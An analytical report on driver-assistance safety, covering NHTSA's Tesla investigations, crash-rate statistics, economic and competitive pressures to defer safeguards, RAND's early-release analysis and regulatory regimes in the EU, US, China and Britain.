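In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using Tesla's newer product, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covers nearly 2.9 million cars and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Accardi. NHTSA had 62 complaints by December, when it sent Tesla questions in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It later extended the deadline for answers to 23 February 2026, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

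Many of the drivers in accidents told regulators that the car had given no warning, which is a different complaint from the one behind the recall. Better driver monitoring may not be enough, because even an attentive driver has little time to stop a car that suddenly sets off through a red light.

The other main case concerns glare, fog and dust. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and wrote software to detect when the cameras could no longer see properly. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's answers in which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

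The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improved detection system the next day. Given the timing, the crash report probably prompted the work. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine incidents. This would count as deferral only if Tesla had a better detector ready and held it back, which the dates do not establish. Still, a company that removes radar has good reason to look for such failures before a fatal crash.

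NHTSA upgraded this case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a required step before it can demand a recall. The case covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) also planned to examine six more recent incidents, and it sent Tesla further questions on 2 July in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file in spring 2026 were either blacked out or Tesla's requests to black out documents, so outsiders can follow little of the investigation.

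Other inquiries have ended in Tesla's favour. In April 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature that lets owners call their car across a car park. It had found only minor damage and no reported injuries, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, and Tesla had fixed the faults by software update. The agency also closed an inquiry into sudden braking without cause, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". In both cases, it said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

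### Looser checks in America, approval in Europe

Tesla has tightened some of its attention checks and relaxed others. In July 2023 NHTSA ordered the company to explain a hidden setting that let cars drive for long periods without prompting the driver to put a hand on the wheel. In 2024 Tesla began to let drivers use Full Self-Driving without regularly tugging the wheel, as long as the cabin camera detected that they were watching the road. In December 2025 Musk told a customer that the latest version would allow texting at the wheel, depending on surrounding traffic.

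The 2024 change is defensible, since a camera can spare attentive drivers needless warnings. Allowing drivers to text is harder to defend, because texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state and removes the supervision that a Level 2 system depends on. If Tesla believes that the software now needs less supervision in slow or light traffic, the consistent course would be to take responsibility for the driving in those conditions, as a manufacturer does at Level 3.

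Tesla sought approval for Europe through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved the supervised version in spring 2026 after lengthy tests. Tesla sells it in Europe as an assisted-driving product. The approval counts in Tesla's favour because engineers with no stake in the company examined the system. It covers a European version that requires the driver to stay attentive, so it does not justify texting while driving.

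### "Engaged" does not mean "caused"

On 22 August 2026, a 2021 Model Y crossed the central grass strip of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, and hit an oncoming SUV, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) later matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further cases.

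American carmakers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 900 metres in that time. The driver may have switched the system off or overridden it, or another vehicle may have hit the car. NHTSA found such explanations for some of the 29 fatal crashes it reviewed in EA22-002. It attributed four to another vehicle and found that seven were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully engaged. It placed 13, fewer than half, in groups that suggested a problem with Autopilot.

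The same caution applies to the police account of the Vineland crash, because a driver can lose control after the car has steered badly. Tesla's logs would probably show what happened, but Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep the relevant details confidential. In August 2025, NHTSA also opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

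### Tesla's case

Tesla has repeatedly told drivers, in the manual and on the screen, that the car cannot drive itself, and this is its main defence. A driver who plays a game at 114 km/h has ignored those warnings and is responsible under the SAE definitions. But NHTSA asked whether Tesla could foresee the misuse and had done enough to prevent it, and the longer drivers kept ignoring the warnings, the weaker Tesla's defence became on that question.

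Tesla also publishes crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025, it claimed one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology in use, against one for roughly every 993,000 miles in Teslas without it. Both figures come from Teslas, so differences in how carmakers detect crashes don't distort the comparison, but differences between roads do. Suppose that Teslas crash once every 5 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 20% of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot would have one crash per 3.6 million miles and manual driving one per 1.2 million, so Autopilot would look three times safer even though it had prevented no crashes.

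Comparing Tesla's figures with those for all American drivers is even riskier. Tesla mostly counts crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. A carmaker that compared its own airbag crashes with all drivers' police-recorded crashes would appear more than five times safer than it was. None of this proves that Autopilot is unsafe. Tesla could make a fair comparison possible by publishing the data it holds on mileage by road type.

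Tesla's ability to detect crashes also makes its safety record look worse. The company has filed about 85% of the Level 2 crash reports NHTSA has received, partly because its cars send a signal when an airbag deploys, while most rivals rely on customer complaints. Suppose two makers each had 1,000 police-recorded crashes, and one learned automatically of the 180 in which airbags deployed while the other heard about 30 from customers. The first would file 86% of the reports despite having the same safety record. NHTSA accepts that this difference in detection affects the totals but says it does not fully account for Tesla's larger share. The agency therefore gave more weight to the circumstances of individual crashes than to the totals, which seems right.

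In May 2026 NHTSA announced that recent Model Ys were the first cars to pass its new driver assistance tests. These cover braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, and warning and steering when a vehicle is in the blind spot. They do not assess Full Self-Driving, or whether a car detects that its driver has stopped watching the road.

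## What pressures lead firms to put off safeguards, and can that be justified?

A firm that delays a product to add a safeguard is sure to lose sales, while the crash it hopes to prevent may never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a carmaker could launch an autopilot now or spend six months improving its driver monitoring. Each month of delay costs 20 million dollars in profit. If the firm launches now, it has a 15% chance of losing 300 million dollars to lawsuits, recalls and a damaged reputation. Waiting cuts that chance to 5%.

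Waiting therefore costs 6 × 20 = 120 million dollars and avoids an expected loss of 0.10 × 300 = 30 million. The firm is 90 million dollars better off if it defers the safeguards. It would wait only if the work took less than six weeks or the possible loss exceeded 1.2 billion dollars.

The $300 million covers only what the firm pays. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, all three people who died were outside the Ford, and none had chosen to rely on BlueCruise. Suppose the same bad outcome also does $1.2 billion of harm to other people, and courts make the firm pay some of it.

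| Case | Cost of waiting ($m) | Expected loss avoided ($m) | Cheaper choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays only its own 300 million | 120 | 30 | Defer |
| The same, but the safeguard takes one month | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| The firm also pays a third of the harm to others | 120 | 70 | Defer |
| The firm also pays all of the harm to others | 120 | 150 | Wait |

Waiting would become cheaper only if the firm had to pay for more than three quarters of the harm to others. Courts can demand that much, as in the Benavides case, where punitive damages raised Tesla's bill to almost twice the compensation the jury awarded. Liability can therefore change the decision, provided the firm expects to lose in court.

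Counting harm to others does not always favour waiting. In this example, waiting is better overall only if that harm exceeds 900 million dollars. The US Department of Transportation values a life at about 13 million dollars, so this is equivalent to about 70 deaths. Because waiting cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, it would prevent about seven expected deaths. A firm with a few thousand cars would probably not cause harm on that scale, but one with two million cars might. However, some of the firm's 120 million dollar loss is not a loss to society, because a customer who buys from a rival still gets a car.

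A public launch date can make a firm more reluctant to delay, since investors may read a missed date as a sign of trouble. Such pressure is plausible at Uber and Cruise, but no known document confirms it.

### When a rival is about to launch

Competition also gives firms more to lose from each month's delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far rivals will cut precautions to finish first. Their subject was the race to build the first powerful AI, but they suggested that the model could apply to other technology races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

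In the model, *n* teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

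Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ* from the cut. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and then faces the extra risk. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or *s* is 1 if that value exceeds 1. At this level of safety, no team can do better by changing its safety alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

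With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table applies the paper's formulas to four examples.

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
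| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher *µ* makes the race safer because capability then decides the winner and skimping on safety gains little. Lower enmity between teams also helps, as do fewer rivals in most cases. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to take more risk to stay ahead.

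These percentages don't describe the car market, where several carmakers can sell autopilots at once and a crash does not end the business for everybody. The model also assumes that each added bit of safety slows a firm by the same amount, and it leaves out customers and regulators. Some safeguards, such as a timer that does not reset after a 0.2-second glance, barely slow a firm at all, so rivalry is a weak excuse for putting them off, even by the model's own logic.

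Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree to leave a dangerous equilibrium together. Carmakers did something similar with automatic emergency braking. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that twenty companies with 99% of US light-vehicle sales promised to make it standard, and that all of them reported equipping at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by the 2023 deadline. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and NHTSA brokered the agreement, so the companies may not have managed it alone. But it shows that competition need not prevent a whole industry from adding a safeguard.

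### Who gets the blame

A firm may expect the human supervisor to take most of the blame for a crash, and so underestimate its own possible loss. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the supervisor to the part of a car that crumples to protect its occupants. In a moral crumple zone, blaming a human operator who had little control over an automated system protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

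One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Aviation rules can also shift blame onto the operator. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot misunderstands the automation and crashes, only the pilot appears to have failed.

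A Level 2 autopilot divides the work similarly. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later charged only the operator. In the Benavides case, however, the jury blamed Tesla as well as the driver. Elish acknowledges that operators do not always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already found the software error by the time the public heard about the case.

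Elish studies public blame rather than legal liability or corporate motives. Her cases explain what happens after an accident, but a firm puts off a safeguard for this reason only if it expects the driver to take the blame. There is little direct evidence that firms expect this. Tesla's repeated warnings that drivers remain responsible are consistent with such an expectation, but a company that sincerely wanted drivers to pay attention would issue the same warnings.

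### Quiet miles and later fixes

A driver rarely learns that a safeguard has prevented a crash. According to Mueller, forward collision warning with automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by half, but researchers had to compare large numbers of cars to detect this. Drivers do notice the annoyance, however, on every trip. Mueller cites a study of more than 2,000 vehicles brought to dealers in 2023. Automatic emergency braking, which mostly stays silent, was on in 93% of them. Among cars with only a lane departure warning, which can sound several times on one journey, 57% had it on. A maker that adds a strict attention warning can therefore expect complaints from customers and little thanks from the ones it protects.

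Uneventful driving can also change what a company regards as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to accept the damage, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She argued that they mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. If the same thing happens in car companies, some decisions to put off safeguards will leave no incriminating memo, because nobody involved thought the risk was unusual.

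Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a broader explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described an organisation as working inside three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Together these pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where it is. Backup safeguards make that boundary harder to locate, because removing one of several usually has no immediate effect.

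Uber fits this description well, since it ran its test cars with a single operator for several months before the Tempe crash. But almost any accident can be made to fit Rasmussen's model afterwards, so Uber's case is weak evidence for it. The model is more useful as a warning that a period without accidents after a firm cuts a safeguard does not show that the cut was safe.

The mileage figures support this warning. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the American average at about one death per 74 million miles. At the time, robotaxi companies were each claiming one to three million miles. Over three million miles, an average human driver would be expected to cause about 0.04 deaths (3 ÷ 74). A system ten times as deadly would be expected to cause 0.4, and would still have a 67% chance of causing none. Showing with 95% confidence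 that a system's fatality rate is no worse than average would take about 222 million miles without a death.

Over-the-air updates make early release more tempting because a company can expect to fix problems cheaply. When General Motors delayed Super Cruise in January 2016, Davies (2016), in *Cadillac delays CT6 Super Cruise to avoid Tesla controversy*, contrasted the delay with Tesla's release of Autopilot by software update, labelled as a beta. The expectation is partly justified, since Tesla's 2023 recall reached almost every car. But an update cannot add a missing camera, and a company may learn of a flaw only through a crash.

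### China in 2025

Several of these pressures were present at once in China's car market in 2025. On 10 February BYD, the country's largest maker of electric cars, announced that it would put its God's Eye driver assistance in almost all its models at no extra charge, including the Seagull, a small car priced at 69,800 yuan (about $9,600). BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, predicted that such systems would become as indispensable as seat belts. Within six weeks, Geely and Chery had announced their own plans for mass-market driver assistance.

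On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to data Xiaomi released three days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its motorway assistance on. It detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within two to four seconds of the warning. Its last confirmed speed was 97 km/h.

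A car at 116 km/h covers 64 metres in two seconds and needs 104 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the shorter interval is right, an attentive driver could not have stopped in time after the warning, but might have seen the roadworks earlier. Xiaomi said the car had warned the driver earlier in the trip about distraction and about keeping his hands on the wheel, and that its emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

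The students' car was the standard SU7, which lacked the lidar fitted to more expensive versions. Xiaomi could therefore fit lidar, but it is unclear whether lidar would have identified the roadworks sooner. The crash is better evidence that price determines which sensors a buyer gets than that Xiaomi put off a safeguard that would have saved the students.

The industry ministry summoned carmakers on 16 April and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, explain its limits, stop exaggerating in advertisements and avoid frequent software updates. The ministry and the market regulator had already issued a notice on tighter control of updates in February, before the crash. In September Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 standard SU7s for a software fix to their motorway assistance, and the ministry published draft mandatory standards.

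Competition is the pressure with the strongest support, because several makers announced similar plans within weeks and could not easily charge more for better equipment when BYD charged nothing. The recall also shows the limits of fixing problems later, since Xiaomi could improve the software remotely but did so almost six months after the deaths.

### Two companies that waited

General Motors faced similar competition and delayed its product. Fortune (2014) reported that its chief executive, Mary Barra, promised in September 2014 to release Super Cruise in 2016. In January 2016 the company moved the launch to 2017. Autoblog (2016) quoted its head of product, Mark Reuss, as saying "It will come out when it is ready".

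Gardner Web's *GM Delays Super Cruise Self-Driving Feature* reports that GM spoke only of refining the technology and introducing it safely. Lie, of GM, later told WardsAuto that the company had needed more work on difficult places such as interchanges, bridges and tunnels. These reasons do not support the idea that GM waited so that it could add the camera that watches the driver. WardsAuto adds that the delay hurt GM's position against competitors.

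In November 2016 the regulator, NHTSA, warned GM in a letter that a car that stops in a traffic lane when its driver does not respond might count as having a safety defect, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Cadillac CT6 Super Cruise delayed due to risky behavior, coming in 2017* (2016). The letter cannot explain the delay, which GM had announced ten months earlier, but it gave the company another reason to be careful.

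Super Cruise launched in 2017 with a camera on the steering column, warnings for drivers who looked away and a lockout for those who ignored them. Axios' *What we're driving* notes that it worked only on motorways that had been mapped in advance. Tesla lacked both the driver monitoring and the restriction to mapped roads. To get the system right, GM launched it about a year later than it had publicly promised. Even so, IIHS later rated the version in a 2023–24 GMC Sierra marginal overall and poor for driver monitoring, although good for attention reminders and emergency procedures.

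GM may also have been thinking of a larger sum than the 300 million dollars in the example. In 2015 it agreed to pay 900 million dollars to settle a criminal case over faulty ignition switches linked to more than a hundred deaths. Nobody at GM seems to have given the settlement as the reason for the delay, but it would have made the cost of a safety failure easy to imagine.

Google went further and abandoned supervised motorway driving. In autumn 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees for their commutes, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers promised to pay constant attention and knew that a camera was filming them, but one turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat. Waymo also cites a NHTSA study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, long enough for a car at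 65 mph to travel almost 500 metres.

In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave a more dramatic account, saying the company dropped the feature a couple of days after a tester fell asleep (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). The 2015 post does not mention anybody sleeping, and Krafcik joined the company two years after the filmed tests. Still, both accounts give the same main reason, and Waymo's videos show drivers misusing the system. The 2015 post adds that the company also wanted to carry people who cannot drive.

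Krafcik said the company had seen motorway automation as a quick way to get on the market, so dropping it meant giving up an earlier launch. Google did not depend on car sales, and its search business could fund years of research, so delay cost it much less than it would have cost a carmaker. These cases show that a company can resist the pressure to launch, but Google's is weak evidence that a company that needs the income could do the same.

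### How many lives could waiting cost?

The best argument for early release is that delay can kill people too. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND examined this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by comparing a policy that allows highly automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

The argument for early deployment is that replacing a human driver with a slightly safer system immediately prevents some deaths. More importantly, the systems improve with experience, so a larger fleet makes later cars safer sooner. By this reasoning, a regulator who waits for near-perfect systems loses the early benefit and slows the learning needed to develop them.

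Two of the scenarios are set out in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Safety reached by 2035 | About 90% better | Not yet on sale |
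| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 520,000 more lives in this comparison. The researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and the safety of ordinary cars. In most of them, early release saved more lives in the short term. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, although *The Enemy of Good* notes that it could save about as many if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment.

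Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model shows the consequences of assumptions and does not predict how quickly cars will improve. The report went through peer review. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

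Most of the projected savings come from assuming that learning from early release leads to a 90% improvement by 2035. Automated cars that covered 10% of miles and were 10% safer would prevent only about 1% of deaths, or some 370 a year at the 2016 level. The report describes rapid improvement without wide deployment as implausible, but Waymo's record casts doubt on this. Mueller cites a 2026 study by the insurers' institute in which Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo achieved this with a few thousand cars and sold none to the public. The study does not establish an 81% cut in deaths, and a larger fleet might have improved faster.

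A regulator would also have trouble applying the 10% rule. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a RAND press release, says that road tests before release would take decades or longer to prove that a car is safe. Kalra herself thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

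Koopman and Widen object to judging safety by total deaths alone. A car that spared a thousand occupants but killed an extra hundred pedestrians would save 900 lives overall, yet it might still be unacceptable because it would move risk onto people who had not chosen it. They also expect people to object to repeated deaths that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total deaths fall. The second objection matters more for safeguards, because leaving out a part the maker could have fitted is different from releasing a car that drives imperfectly.

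### Does the argument cover a missing camera?

RAND argues for releasing imperfect systems because their driving improves with experience on public roads. A driver-monitoring camera does not depend on that experience in the same way, because engineers can test much of its performance in simulators and parked cars, as the NTSB's phone test of Ford's camera showed. RAND's argument therefore does not justify leaving out the camera.

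The best reply is that adding the camera takes time, and more people would die during the delay. Dividing RAND's 520,000 lives by the 20-year delay gives 26,000 lives a year, or 13,000 for six months, far more than better monitoring could save in the same period. This estimate is crude because the scenarios also differ in how quickly people buy the cars. It also describes a delay by the whole industry, and one firm's delay would lead to far fewer deaths. But the reply would still be serious if the delayed product prevented deaths.

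There is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS (2024) reports on a study of insurance claims by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurers' statistics body. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding adaptive cruise control or the full ProPILOT Assist partial automation system brought no further benefit. For BMW and Mini cars, the reduction was 13%, or 25% with adaptive cruise control, and adding partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

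Many insurance claims come from low-speed collisions in places where few people use an autopilot, so claims data could miss a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. The Nissan results initially seemed to favour partial automation. Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer.

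But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT Assist because below 37 mph its steering works only behind another vehicle. The benefit also appeared greatest in the dark, and the cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. Cicchino concluded that something other than the automation, possibly the headlights, explained the result. She found no significant effect on lane departure crashes in the BMWs.

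These studies could have missed a small benefit, because neither recorded whether the system was on during a crash. The cars were also five to eleven years old in 2024, so newer systems may do better. In the latest summary, updated in 2026, Mueller still says that nobody knows whether partial automation improves safety. The summary also gives an upper limit for motorway systems, since eliminating every crash on American interstates would reduce road deaths by 17%.

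Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one autopilot system had 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment. The same cars could still look safer than the national average because they had newer safety features. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" because emergency braking reduces the danger and the autopilot adds some of it back. The analysis shows why comparing a new Level 2 car with the average car on the road is misleading, though one analysis of early users does not prove that newer systems are dangerous.

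On this evidence, RAND's numbers do not justify releasing a Level 2 system without a driver camera. Nobody has shown that the system prevents deaths, so nobody can show that waiting six months would cause any. The argument for early release applies better to driverless cars with results like Waymo's, and better still to automatic emergency braking, which has a proven benefit. Delaying emergency braking to remove its last false alarms could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

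A defender of early release could answer that engineers use data from customers' cars to develop driverless ones, so even a Level 2 system with no direct benefit may lead to safer cars sooner. This is possible, although Waymo reached driverless operation without selling a Level 2 system. The argument would justify putting cars on the road to collect data, but the same cars could collect it while a camera checked that their drivers were watching the road.

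## Which rules require these safeguards, and do they apply before release?

A European authority must approve a Level 2 system before customers can use it. In the United States, the maker decides when the system is ready, and the regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong. A missing safeguard could therefore block a launch in Europe, while in the United States it could lead to a recall years later or to no regulatory action.

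### One feature, two routes to market

Suppose a carmaker has written software that keeps the car in its lane, controls its speed and changes lanes when the driver agrees. It wants to offer the software in both places.

In the European Union, the maker applies to a national approval authority of its choice under Regulation (EU) 2018/858. It submits documents on how the system works, where it may operate and what it does after a fault. A testing organisation appointed by the authority, called a technical service, then checks the car against the relevant UN rules, chiefly Regulation 171. The checks cover the driver's override, the timing of the attention warnings and the car's response to a driver who ignores them. Every member state must accept the resulting approval. If the rules do not yet allow a feature, the maker can seek an exemption by showing that the feature is at least as safe as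 the rules require. At first, the exemption applies only in the country that grants it, though other countries can accept it.

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards instead of applying for government approval. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not lane centring or driver monitoring. A carmaker can therefore release software for either to drivers as soon as its engineers finish it.

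Suppose customers complain about the warnings, and the maker wants to let drivers look away for 15 seconds instead of 5 before the first warning. Regulation 171 sets the limit at 5 seconds, so a European authority would have to refuse the change. In Ohio, the change would break no specific rule. NHTSA could treat it as a safety defect, but would first need evidence that the risk was unreasonable. Its Autopilot investigation began in August 2021 and led to a recall in December 2023.

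Approval before sale has weaknesses too. Makers can choose which authority to use and pay for the tests, which may reward lenient authorities. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European approval for years with software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently on the road. Authorities also test only what the rule covers. Regulation 171 counts a 0.2-second look at the road as renewed attention, so Ford's timer in San Antonio might have passed that part of the check, but Ford would have had to explain how its system dealt with repeated short glances.

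### Four markets compared

The table shows each safeguard's status as of December 2026. "Mandatory" means the law requires the safeguard on new cars, or on new cars with the relevant feature. "Voluntary" means official guidance, a recommended standard or an industry pledge calls for it. "Absent" means neither applies.

| Safeguard | European Union | United States | China | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
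| Driver can override Level 2 steering | Mandatory | Absent | Voluntary; mandatory for new types from January 2027 under a 2025 draft | Mandatory |
| Level 2 system checks on its driver | Mandatory | Absent | Voluntary; same draft | Mandatory, mainly as a check for hands on the wheel |
| Distraction warning, with or without an autopilot | Mandatory for new types since July 2024 and all new cars since July 2026 | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |
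| Automatic emergency braking | Mandatory for new types since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024 | Voluntary; mandatory from 2029 | Voluntary; mandatory from January 2028 | Absent; proposed in January 2026 |
| Crash data recorder | Mandatory, including the state of assistance systems | Voluntary | Mandatory since 2022 for basic crash data | Absent |
| Security baseline | Mandatory for new types since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024 | Voluntary | Mandatory for new types since January 2026 | Mandatory for new types since June 2026 |
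| Approval of a driverless system | Mandatory | Absent at federal level; some states require permits | Mandatory | Mandatory once the 2024 Act fully applies, planned for late 2027 |

The American date for emergency braking comes from Modern Tire Dealer's *ADAS Bill Advances to House Floor* (2026).

The NTSB notes that the European distraction warning works during manual driving as well as with an autopilot. The car must warn a driver who has looked down and away from the road for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds. Ford's first alert in San Antonio came after 5 seconds. With a 3.5-second limit, it would have come 1.5 seconds earlier, or 50 metres sooner at 120 km/h, but the limit would still have missed the driver's shorter glances just before the crash.

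### What the engineering standards ask

These laws mostly specify what a car must do, and three private standards describe how engineers should look for ways it might fail to do so.

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure, E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (controllability, C0 to C3). If all three ratings are at least 1, their sum determines the safety level. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower sums need only ordinary quality control.

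A fault that makes the steering computer turn the car towards the next lane at 110 km/h could kill somebody, so its severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on fast roads, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends on what the engineers assume about the driver.

| Assumption about the driver | Share who would avoid harm | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
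| Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road | At least 99% | C1 | 8 | B |
| Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road | 90% to 99% | C2 | 9 | C |
| Hands off the wheel, often looking away | Under 90% | C3 | 10 | D |

The shares attached to each kind of driver are invented for this example, and the result depends heavily on them. Level D sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, while level B allows one in 10 million. If a million cars each use the system for 400 hours a year, the limits work out to 4 failures a year at level D and 40 at level B. A maker that assumes an attentive driver can therefore build a cheaper system. Victor's test-track experiment gives reason to doubt that 90% of hands-off drivers would react in time, although the car in that experiment failed to react rather than steering wrongly.

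ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers unsafe behaviour when nothing has broken, such as when the neural network misses an overturned lorry. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, such as the one in Philadelphia who held a phone between their eyes and the road. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger such behaviour, change the design or narrow the operational design domain, and test again. They also search for unlisted dangerous situations through simulation, long road tests and reports from cars in use. It is hard to decide when to stop searching. Under the standard, the maker sets and justifies its own target for this.

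UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not cover Level 2. It calls for a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including maintenance, the behaviour of other road users and what the company will measure after release. It sets no required mileage or pass mark. A maker could follow it and still release an unsafe car if the evidence in its safety case were poor, so the standard also calls for an independent assessment.

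No regulator enforces these standards as law. European authorities require a safety analysis under the UN rules, and carmakers commonly use ISO 26262 to produce one. They also write the standard into supplier contracts, and a court may treat it as evidence of what careful engineers do. NHTSA requires none of the three standards.

### American recalls and crash reports

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even when no standard applies to the part. This power covers features that nobody had thought of when the standards were written. But the agency needs evidence of the defect, and for an autopilot most of that evidence comes from crashes.

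The agency has therefore required crash reports since 2021. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a company has five days from learning of a serious crash to report it. Before the amendment, companies had one day to report the worst of these crashes. For Level 2, a crash counts if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash in which a car is towed away but none of the other conditions is met now needs a report only at Level 3 and above. The NTSB's crash report still lists towing as a trigger for Level 2, which contradicts the text of the order.

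Companies that break the order face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report that arrived 30 days late could cost about $836,000, which is not much for a large carmaker.

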